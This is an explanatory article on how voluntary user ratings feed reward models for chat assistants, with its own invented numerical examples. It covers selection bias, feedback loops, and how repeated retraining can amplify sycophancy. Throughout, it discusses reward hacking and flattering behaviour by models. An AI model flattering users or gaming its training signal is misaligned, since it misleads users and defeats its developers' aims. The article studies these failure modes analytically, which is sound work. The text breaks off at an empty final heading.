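# Training a deployed AI model on the conversations its users choose to rate: selection bias and feedback loops

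## How user ratings become training data

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. Developers train these models first on a large amount of writing, then on examples of good answers and judgements about which answers are good. Many chat assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or a heart, next to each answer, and some developers use the clicks to train later versions of the model. Users rate only a small fraction of the answers they get, and the rated answers may not resemble the rest. Training on them can push a model in directions its developers never chose, such as towards flattery or towards repeating whatever already drew clicks.

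### From a click to a new model

Suppose a user asks an assistant to review a business plan, likes the encouraging reply and presses thumbs-up. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company can then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar rule for consumers. *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train on it. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but it makes an exception for chats that someone rates. For users who have opted out, whether a conversation is available for training therefore depends largely on whether they rate it.

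Next, the developer turns the click into a label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with heart reactions. The team assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the model's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team oversampled those that did until they made up a tenth of the data. A 0 can mean that the user hated the answer, found it fine, or has never used the button.

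The developer uses these examples to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will judge a response. Han and colleagues built theirs from a small language model by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single number, the probability that a given answer in a given conversation will get a heart. A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no user ever saw. Ratings from a small share of conversations can therefore influence the deployed model's behaviour in all of them, which is why it matters so much where the ratings came from.

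Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model in training goes by the name of policy: a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the loop. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges $\theta$ so that well-scored answers become more likely. In its simplest form the nudge is

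$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction of change that makes answer $y$ more probable. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was, usually relative to the average. The update makes the answer more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. No one shows the model a correct answer during this loop.

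A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy under this kind of pressure tends to find the places where the approximation fails. Reward hacking is the usual term for that: scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. As a brake, developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the model as it stood before the round, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

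$$R(x,y) \;=\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalised for departing from an earlier model. The penalty, whose average is called the KL divergence, prevents abrupt changes in behaviour. But because it measures distance from the earlier model rather than from the behaviour the developers want, it preserves flattery if the earlier model already flattered people.

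Some developers use ratings in rejection sampling, which optimizes for them less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe this technique in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They generated several candidate answers to each prompt, ranked them using predicted thumbs-ups as one of the scores, and trained the model to imitate the highest-ranked answers.

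Before release, the new model has to pass a set of checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests and finally an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns some users to the new version and compares the results with those from the old one. The results include thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. User approval can therefore be used both to train the model and to evaluate it, and the comparison will not reveal a distortion common to both uses. After release, users rate some of their conversations with the new model, and the next round begins. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions in about 15 months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, describes a cycle that can produce a new version every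 five hours.

### How much a rating counts

Ratings are rarely the only reward. OpenAI says it tries to score whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them. Each signal gets a weight. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. They applied the three rewards to separate sets of prompts, but the effect of a weight is easiest to see when the scores are added together.

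Suppose the business plan from the earlier example contains a costing error. A candid answer points the error out, while an encouraging one praises the plan and mentions the error in passing. In this invented example, the candid answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for its chance of a heart, and the encouraging answer scores 0.7 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, the candid answer totals 0.58 and the encouraging one 0.55. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.3, the encouraging answer leads by 0.67 to 0.62. The order flips at a weight of 0.175. The weight on helpfulness hasn't changed, but it is now a smaller share of the total. OpenAI partly blamed this kind of dilution for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

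### Annotators and users

Paid workers are the older and still standard source of human judgement. The general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became widely known through OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected them partly with a screening test, and gave them detailed instructions. Today developers mostly buy such judgements from specialist firms. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around half a million dollars and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, with workers following long documents that spell out priorities and corner cases.

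Annotators differ statistically from users who choose what to rate, because they judge whatever the developer gives them, even conversations they find dull. Nie and colleagues sampled real traffic for their annotators. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening turns, and no single character could supply more than 3%. They adjusted the sample in other respects to match either the traffic as a whole or a target set in advance.

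Users have no duty to rate responses. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chat interfaces, contrasts the "more active and voluntary" role that a feedback button offers people with their involuntary role when developers train on their writing. Because rating is voluntary, the developer learns a user's opinion only when the user chooses to give it. The chance that a given interaction gets a rating, its rating probability, can depend on the user, the topic, and how good the answer was.

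Annotation also has weaknesses. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers, and an annotator reading a stranger's conversation cannot tell whether the advice worked. Han and colleagues object that annotators follow rules written by researchers and may not share the priorities of everyday users. Rating buttons collect judgments from the users themselves, but researchers generally cannot select a suitable set of conversations to be rated, as they can with annotation.

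User ratings appeal to developers because they cost almost nothing to collect once the rating button exists, and a popular product produces millions of conversations to rate. The ratings concern the current model, whereas a bought dataset may describe an older model's answers. They also come from the people the product is supposed to serve. Jackson and colleagues point out that a coding company can simulate a computer quite well for training but has much more trouble simulating the person using it. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

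### Clicks, behaviour and comparisons

An explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, is one the user gives on purpose. Han and colleagues, however, call hearts "implicit", although a user has to press and hold a message to leave one. Developers also infer approval from behavioural signals, which are actions users take for other reasons. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the user would carry on the conversation within ten minutes. Cursor tracks whether the code its assistant wrote stays in the project and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction.

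Users' follow-up messages contain a lot of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and marked every message in which the user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, asked for missing information or praised the answer. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the users' messages contained such feedback, and very little of it was praise. Behavioural signals thus cover far more of the traffic than rating buttons do, but they are harder to interpret. A user who keeps talking may be enjoying the exchange or may be making a third attempt to get a usable answer. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to find the feedback in whole conversations, it found only about 36% of it. Follow-up messages also miss users who give up and close the window.

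Ratings also differ in whether they score one answer or compare two. Thumbs and hearts score a single answer. Annotators more often see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to do this too. The usual model for comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,A)\,-\,r(x,B)\right)}}.$$

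In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that would raise both equally, such as a cheerful user or a pleasant subject, cancels out. With single ratings it does not cancel, and a reward model can partly succeed by recognising which kinds of conversation attract approval. Nie and colleagues found this in their thumbs models. The balance of positive and negative labels differed greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the label by detecting the task. This would be harmless if it shifted the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, since reinforcement learning depends on which answer to a given prompt scores higher. It does harm when a style is associated with a topic. If romantic conversations draw hearts and are also full of endearments, the reward model may give endearments higher scores,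 and the policy may then start using them in unrelated conversations, such as those about taxes.

Comparisons inside a chat product are still subject to selection bias, because users can ignore a request to choose between two replies as easily as they can ignore a thumbs-up button.

### Sycophancy and drift

The fault that people most often trace to user ratings is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reviews several narrower definitions and credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular one, under which a sycophantic model prefers answers that match the user's beliefs to true ones. That definition covers a model that endorses a wrong answer to a sum, but not one that praises a reckless plan without stating a falsehood. The second case is closer to what worried OpenAI in 2025, when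 it described a model validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. None of the definitions counts agreeing with a user who is right as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways of measuring sycophancy and complained that the research does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Two studies of "sycophancy" may therefore measure different things.

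Drift is the broader term for any movement of a model's behaviour away from what its developers specified. Identifying it requires a specification, and two large developers publish theirs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public target for how the company's models should behave. The Spec includes defaults on honesty and against sycophancy, and a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time spent in the product. OpenAI concedes that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. Anthropic published its counterpart, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage reliance that is against a person's real interest, and warn that technology can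 easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. They also admit that the model's behaviour may depart from the text.

These documents make drift at least partly measurable. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. However, OpenAI revises the Spec, and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a gap between a model and the text may mean only that the text has changed. Evidence of drift therefore requires testing successive models against the same version of the Spec.

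OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the principles in its Model Spec, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the April 2025 update. However, a thumbs-up records that a user was pleased, and the Spec's principles require more than pleasing the user.

### Three candidate causes

Training on user ratings can make a model more flattering for three different reasons, which call for different remedies. Observing the increase in flattery is not enough to identify the cause.

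If the users who rate conversations, or the occasions on which they do so, differ systematically from the rest, the developer gets a distorted picture of what users think. This is selection bias. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a reward model trained on 4,340 conversations that Amazon Alexa users had scored, and acknowledges in a footnote that leaving out the unscored conversations introduces "a significant bias". Collecting a rating from everyone, or from a random sample, would remove this bias.

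Another problem is that users might prefer agreeable answers. A model trained on their ratings would then learn to flatter even if every user rated every answer, because the ratings would accurately reflect that preference.

When retraining is repeated, each model's answers shape the conversations its successor learns from, creating a feedback loop. A bias too small to notice after one round may grow over many, whether it comes from which users rate or from what they like.

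## Why rated conversations misrepresent the rest

Programmers at Google can rate each answer from an assistant named Cider Chat with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 of them held about 6,300 conversations with it over nine weeks and rated roughly 200 answers, or 0.6% of the turns. Those ratings came from only 2% of the conversations. A small share can represent the whole if it is picked at random, which is how a pollster can learn a country's opinion from a thousand people. But the programmers chose which answers to rate, so how well the ratings represent the other conversations depends on how they chose.

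### Why ratings are missing

Statisticians classify gaps in data by their cause. The scheme goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps. To apply it to chat ratings, let $Y$ be 1 if the user was satisfied with a conversation and 0 if not, $R$ be 1 if the user rated it, and $X$ be everything the developer has on record, such as the topic and length. The rating probability is $P(R=1 \mid X, Y)$.

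Ratings are missing completely at random if every conversation is equally likely to be rated. An app could achieve this by requiring a rating after a random 1% of conversations and accepting no others.

Ratings are missing at random if the probability that a conversation is rated varies only with $X$. The name is confusing because some conversations may still be much more likely than others to be rated. For example, people asking about code might rate twice as often as people asking about poems. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate within each topic, the developer can estimate approval for each topic separately and weight the results by the topic's share of real traffic. A plain average over all ratings would give coding too much weight.

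Ratings are missing not at random if the probability of a rating depends on $Y$ even among conversations with the same recorded features. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an online textbook chapter, gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often with heavy objects. The recorded weights will then be too low on average, and no one can detect the error from those weights alone. The same problem occurs in an opinion poll when people with weak opinions don't answer.

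Whether ratings are missing at random or missing not at random depends partly on what the developer has recorded. If impatient users rate more often and are also harder to please, the developer may be able to treat the ratings as missing at random, but only if it can identify those users. Otherwise, the ratings are missing not at random.

Music ratings provide unusually direct evidence that what people choose to rate differs from the rest. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed users of Yahoo's internet radio service in 2006 and analysed data from 5,400 of them. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", against 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. The researchers then gave each person ten randomly chosen songs to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for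 these songs than for the ones people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both by choice and in the random set, and the two ratings agreed well, so people hadn't simply become stricter.

Part of that difference came from the radio service, which played songs to suit each listener. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2019) separates a recommender's selection of what to show from users' selection of what to rate. Chat assistants have both kinds of selection. Users can only rate answers that the current model writes, so a style it rarely uses will rarely get a rating, however much people would like it.

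### The error in the average

Suppose a developer estimates satisfaction by taking the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, and suppose users rate honestly, giving a thumbs-up when satisfied and a thumbs-down when not. Write $E$ for an average over all conversations, rated or not. The developer's estimate is the fraction of conversations that are both satisfying and rated, divided by the fraction that are rated. Subtracting the true satisfaction rate $E[Y]$ gives the error:

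$$\frac{E[RY]}{E[R]} - E[Y] \;=\; \frac{E[RY]-E[R]\,E[Y]}{E[R]} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{E[R]}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between being rated and being satisfied. It is negative if dissatisfied users rate more readily and positive if satisfied users do. The denominator is the share of conversations that are rated, which in a large log is nearly equal to the mean rating probability. This share is small for chat products, so even a slight covariance can produce a large error. If a share $q$ of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users rate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$, the covariance is $q(1-q)(p_1-p_0)$.

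In an invented example, 50,000 of 80,000 conversations satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 12.5% of the time, so the developer receives 2,500 thumbs-up and 3,750 thumbs-down. That is 40% approval, although 62.5% of all the conversations satisfied the user. The formula gives the same gap. The covariance is $0.625 \times 0.375 \times (0.05 - 0.125) \approx -0.0176$ and the mean rating probability is about 0.078. Dividing the covariance by the mean gives −0.225, or 22.5 percentage points too low.

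More traffic doesn't help. Ten times as many conversations would bring 25,000 thumbs-up and 37,500 thumbs-down, still 40%. Nor would a more prominent button that doubled both rating probabilities, because the result depends only on their ratio. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the error as a product of three factors:

$$\text{error} \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

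Here $f$ is the share of cases on record, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that quantity and being on record. The number of ratings enters the formula only through $f$. Meng applied this to a survey of the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would have been only as accurate, in mean squared error, as a random sample of about 400. In the invented example the correlation is about −0.135, and the same calculation shows that the 6,250 ratings are about as accurate as five conversations picked at random.

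Developers rarely check the conversations that nobody rated. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, checked them for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the US public in 2022. Crowdworkers judged samples of its messages and considered 82.5% of the unrated ones good, but only about 48% of the users' own ratings were thumbs-up.

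Selection explains only part of that gap. The crowdworkers also judged rated messages, and they often disagreed with the users. They approved of 90% of the messages users had liked and between 38% and 71% of the messages users had disliked, depending on the complaint. Weighted by the number of ratings of each kind, their approval of rated messages was about 68%, roughly 14 points lower than their approval of unrated ones. The other 20 points or so of the gap arise because users judged the same messages more harshly than the crowdworkers did.

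### A biased average and a biased comparison

A developer who reported 40% satisfaction in the invented example would be badly wrong. Training on the same ratings might still do no harm, because training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare, and ratings can reflect that accurately even when the overall satisfaction rate is wrong.

Keep the rating probabilities at 5% and 12.5%, and suppose that clear answers satisfy 80% of users while muddled ones satisfy 60%. Among rated conversations, approval comes to 62% for clear answers and 38% for muddled ones. Both figures are too low, but the order is right. The reason is easier to see in odds, meaning satisfied users per dissatisfied user. The true odds are 4 for clear answers and 1.5 for muddled ones, and the observed odds are 1.6 and 0.6. Selection has multiplied both by 0.4, the ratio of 5% to 12.5%. In general, for an answer of kind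 $x$,

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, R=1)}{P(Y=0 \mid x, R=1)} \;=\; \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} \times \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

If the last ratio is the same for every kind of answer, it drops out of any comparison between them.

Medical researchers rely on this property in case-control studies, where they deliberately distort the overall rate of disease by recruiting many people with a rare disease and some without it. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the result for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Selection on the outcome adds $\log(p_1/p_0)$ to the model's intercept, but the coefficients that describe differences between cases remain correct in large samples. Meta's oversampling of hearts is the same kind of deliberate selection. It inflates the predicted chance of a heart but needn't change which answer gets the higher prediction.

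Ratings preserve the comparison between clear and muddled answers only on the odds scale. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) notes that outcome-dependent sampling hides average differences in risk. Clear answers actually satisfy 20 percentage points more users than muddled ones, but the gap in the ratings is 24 points. A developer who uses predicted approval as a reward would still favour clear answers, but by somewhat too much, which matters when that reward is weighed against others for helpfulness and safety.

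A reward model that is too simple can even rank responses in the wrong order. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) describes a made-up medical study in which the effect of oatmeal depends on a person's history, but the fitted model assumes the same effect for everyone. Case-control sampling changed how much each group counted, which reversed the model's conclusion about oatmeal. A reward model could make a similar mistake if it learned a single value for praise, when praise pleases people sharing a poem and annoys people fixing a bug. Large language models can represent such differences, but a reward model still has to learn them from the data it gets.

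A more serious danger is that an answer's style affects whether users rate it. In the next example, also with invented numbers, some answers agree with the user and others correct the user. Each style satisfies 70% of the people who receive it.

| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of satisfied users who rate | 4% | 1% |
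| Thumbs-up | 280 | 70 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of dissatisfied users who rate | 2% | 4% |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 120 |
| Approval among rated conversations | 82% | 37% |

These numbers could arise if users who enjoy being agreed with press thumbs-up, while those who find the agreement useless leave without rating. Users who are glad to be corrected may go off to fix the mistake without rating the answer, while those who resent the correction press thumbs-down. A reward model trained on these ratings would strongly favour agreement, even though both kinds of answer satisfy users equally often. Answers that correct the user would have to satisfy about 95% of users to match the approval rating of answers that agree.

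Together, the two styles collect 350 thumbs-up and 180 thumbs-down, for an overall approval of 66%, compared with a true figure of 70%. A developer who checked the average against a proper survey would find it nearly right and might trust the ratings, even though the comparison between the two styles, which training depends on, is badly wrong.

Epidemiologists have a measure for this distortion. *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations* deals with researchers who see only patients with symptoms and want to know whether two viruses tend to occur together. The answer, expressed as a ratio of odds, is undistorted only if a factor $M$, built from four selection probabilities, equals 1. For the two styles of answer, the factor is

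$$M \;=\; \frac{p_1(\text{agree}) \,/\, p_0(\text{agree})}{p_1(\text{correct}) \,/\, p_0(\text{correct})} \;=\; \frac{0.04/0.02}{0.01/0.04} \;=\; 8.$$

The true odds of satisfaction are the same for both styles, but the observed odds are eight times higher for agreement.

Actual distortions can be much milder. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compares a full health survey with the participants who agreed to have their data linked to another database. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a bowel examination was 0.69 in the full survey and 0.76 among those who agreed. More extreme patterns of consent could have reversed the association, but the paper describes them as unlikely. A comparable figure for chat ratings can't be calculated from counts of thumbs alone, because they don't show how satisfied the users who didn't rate were.

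### Selection by user, topic, moment and feeling

Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users left any feedback, so the rest had no direct influence on a model trained on it. *Constraining Participation*, which surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, found that daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. The association was weak, and the sample, recruited partly on AI forums, doesn't represent ChatGPT's users. Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. If frequent raters have different preferences from other users, their ratings bias the comparison between answers. For example, if they like terse answers and most people don't, the reward model will learn to favour terseness. Without information about who is typing, it can't limit that preference to the people who share it.

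Users also rate conversations on some topics more than others. Han and colleagues report that Meta's hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. On its own, selection by topic may distort an average only slightly. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated ratings on about 10,000 answers in 18 topics, using quality scores from GPT-4 as the truth. By that standard, 62.5% of the answers were good. When the probability of a rating varied only between topics, from 2% to 12%, approval among rated answers differed from the true figure by 2.5 percentage points. Such errors stay small unless the model does unusually well or badly on the heavily rated topics.

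When people rate also affects what their ratings mean. Han and colleagues found that users often leave a heart to end a conversation on a warm note. The heart may be thanks for advice given five messages earlier, but the training data attaches it to the last answer, which may be little more than a goodbye. The reward model can then learn to reward the way conversations end. People who gave up halfway never reached a closing message to put a heart on.

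Selection by feeling is the most damaging of the four. Morandi and Viswanathan added it to their simulation by letting dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones, by a factor that varied between topics. The average was 18 points too low when the factor went up to 3, 36 points too low when it went up to 10, and 43 points too low when it went up to 30. Their assumption that dissatisfied users rate more often may be wrong for a product whose only button is a heart, but the simulation does show that selection by feeling distorts an average much more than selection by topic.

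Whether people leave a rating can depend on how strongly they feel, as well as on whether they feel positive or negative. The radio listeners rated songs they loved or hated, and often didn't rate songs they felt indifferent about. If chat users do the same, a style that delights four in ten of them and bores the rest could get more thumbs-up than a style everyone finds useful but unremarkable, with hardly any more thumbs-down.

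A developer can often adjust for selection by user, topic or moment, because the logs record the account, the subject and the position of each message. Selection by feeling is harder to adjust for, because the logs don't show how users who gave no rating felt. The causes also act together in practice. In the comparison between agreement and correction, feeling combines with style, because agreement satisfies users and makes them more willing to rate an answer that agrees with them than one that corrects them.

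### Counting unrated answers as negatives

So far the developer has discarded unrated conversations. Meta instead gave them the label 0, which changes what the reward model learns. The field that studies this situation is called learning from positive and unlabelled data, and Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey it. A model that treats every unlabelled case as a negative learns to predict the probability of a label, which for an answer of kind $x$ is

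$$P(\text{heart} \mid x) \;=\; p_1(x) \times P(Y=1 \mid x).$$

If a positive rating counts as 1 and anything else counts as 0, an answer's expected score is the chance that it satisfies the user multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user rates it. The rating habits of dissatisfied users don't affect this score, because their silence and their complaints both count as 0.

If satisfied users are equally likely to react to every kind of answer, then $p_1$ is constant and the scores rank answers correctly, even if they are tiny. Bekker and Davis also describe a weaker condition that preserves the order, in which people are more likely to label clear successes than doubtful ones. Suppose one answer satisfies 90% of users, and 6% of those satisfied users leave a heart. Another satisfies 60%, and 2% of those leave a heart. The scores are 5.4% and 1.2%. The better answer still scores higher,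 but the ratio between the two has grown from 1.5 to 4.5.

Counting unrated conversations as negative can help or hurt, depending on whether it is satisfied or dissatisfied users whose rating habits vary between answer styles. In the table above, agreeing answers get a thumbs-up in 2.8% of conversations and correcting answers in 0.7%, so agreeing answers still score higher, now by a factor of four. If 2% of satisfied users had rated in both cases, the two styles would have tied at 1.4%, however often dissatisfied users rated. Discarding unrated conversations would still have favored agreeing answers in that case, with 70% of their ratings positive against 54% for correcting answers, which draw more thumbs-down.

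Counting unrated answers as negatives can inflate the scores of answers that end a conversation. Suppose users are twice as likely to rate the last answer as any other, whether or not they liked it. If the developer discards unrated answers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down both double, so the approval rate doesn't change. If the developer counts unrated answers as negatives, the last answer's score doubles even though it satisfies no more users than other answers do.

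In a real product, Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalised answers that rightly declined a request, which they attributed to users' reluctance to react positively to a refusal. A user may accept that the assistant was right to refuse and still not send a heart. The reward model can't distinguish that user from one who was angry. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, saw only marginal improvement, and relied on the separate reward for safety instead. Hearts alone can't show how much of the penalty comes from satisfied users who didn't react and how much comes from users who disliked the refusal.

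### When selection is harmless

Selection doesn't harm training if it doesn't change how the answers to a given prompt compare. Random selection meets that condition on average, although a small random sample is noisy. Selection that depends only on recorded facts also meets it, if the developer's analysis accounts for those facts.

Selection by feeling can also be harmless, depending on how the developer treats unrated answers. If the developer drops them, the ratio $p_1/p_0$ has to be the same for all competing answers. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2011) expresses conditions of this sort as statements of independence. One that suffices here is that, among equally satisfied users, an answer's style doesn't affect whether they rate it. If the developer counts unrated answers as negatives, only $p_1$ has to be the same. Neither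 condition is very plausible for flattery and criticism, which tend to provoke different reactions, but the size and even the direction of the resulting bias can be measured.

Testing a reward model on ratings held back from training won't measure selection bias. Marlin and colleagues point out that these ratings come from the same self-selected users and items as the training data, so a model can predict them well and still be wrong about everything else. Their own test avoided this problem because listeners rated randomly selected songs instead of choosing which ones to rate.

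## How repeated retraining can amplify a tendency

How much a rewarded tendency grows over repeated rounds of training depends heavily on which earlier model the developer uses as the reference in each round, a choice users never see.

### The arithmetic of one round

If training finds the policy with the highest possible reward after the penalty for straying from the reference, and the reference is the old model, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward:

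$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every answer to a prompt. The weight on the penalty, $\beta$, determines how much a difference in reward changes the probabilities. If one answer's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7. When $\beta$ is small, slight differences in reward can therefore produce large changes in behaviour.

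Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are agreeable, that they earn 0.5 more reward than the others, and that $\beta$ is 1. The odds of an agreeable answer are then 0.25. Training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, which gives 0.41, or a share of 29%. If each later round starts from the latest model and uses it as the reference, the odds grow by the same factor each time. The share reaches 40% after the second round, 53% after the third and 65% after the fourth. Under this formula, it keeps rising toward 100% with further rounds.

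If the developer instead ties every round to the original model, and the reward stays the same, the share stays at 29% however often the developer retrains, because every round has the same solution.

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any product. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, and rewards change when developers retrain the reward model. But the compounding is a general property of the formula. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.5t}$ after $t$ rounds, the same as if the developer had trained once with $\beta$ divided by $t$. Four rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.25$, a quarter of the intended penalty.

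Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found the same relation without a reward model. If users pick their favourite from a large number of outputs and the developer trains the next model only to imitate the picks, $t$ rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with $\beta = 1/t$. This equivalence concerns the ideal end point of training, and the training method can still affect the result in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the equivalence for a developer who repeatedly resets the reference model, but in the paper's experiments, resetting led to answers of higher true quality than lowering $\beta$ did.

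A rare tendency grows slowly at first. With the same reward gap, a tendency that appears in 1% of answers rises to only 1.6% in the first round, a change that a routine evaluation could easily miss. It passes 50% in the tenth round.

### Amplification without a loop

In the example, the share of agreeable answers rose from 20% to 29% before anyone had retrained on the new model's output. One round is enough to bias a model, with no feedback loop. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this single step. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed and 0 if it doesn't. For any one prompt, training changes the rate of such answers by

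$$E_{\text{new}}[g] - E_{\text{old}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)}{E_{\text{old}}\!\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\right]}.$$

This has the same form as the error in an average of self-selected ratings, except that here training gives some answers more weight than others. In the worked example, the covariance is about 0.104 and the divisor about 1.13, which gives the rise of 9 percentage points.

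The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In that case, sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the old model's high-scoring answers, and falls if they are under-represented. When $\beta$ is large, comparing the average rewards of sycophantic and other answers is enough to tell which will happen. A model that almost never or almost always endorses the false belief changes very little, because the covariance is close to zero.

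Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the people who compare answers. With an ideal reward model and unlimited data, the gap depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. The reward model can therefore favour correction even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the advice there is dangerous. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average.

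To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the team then optimised for these rewards, by generating several answers per prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, which were the majority.

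They also conjecture, but don't test, that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share the misconception. If they are right, this stronger tilt applies to every thumbs-up in a chat product, where the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt.

### Three feedback loops

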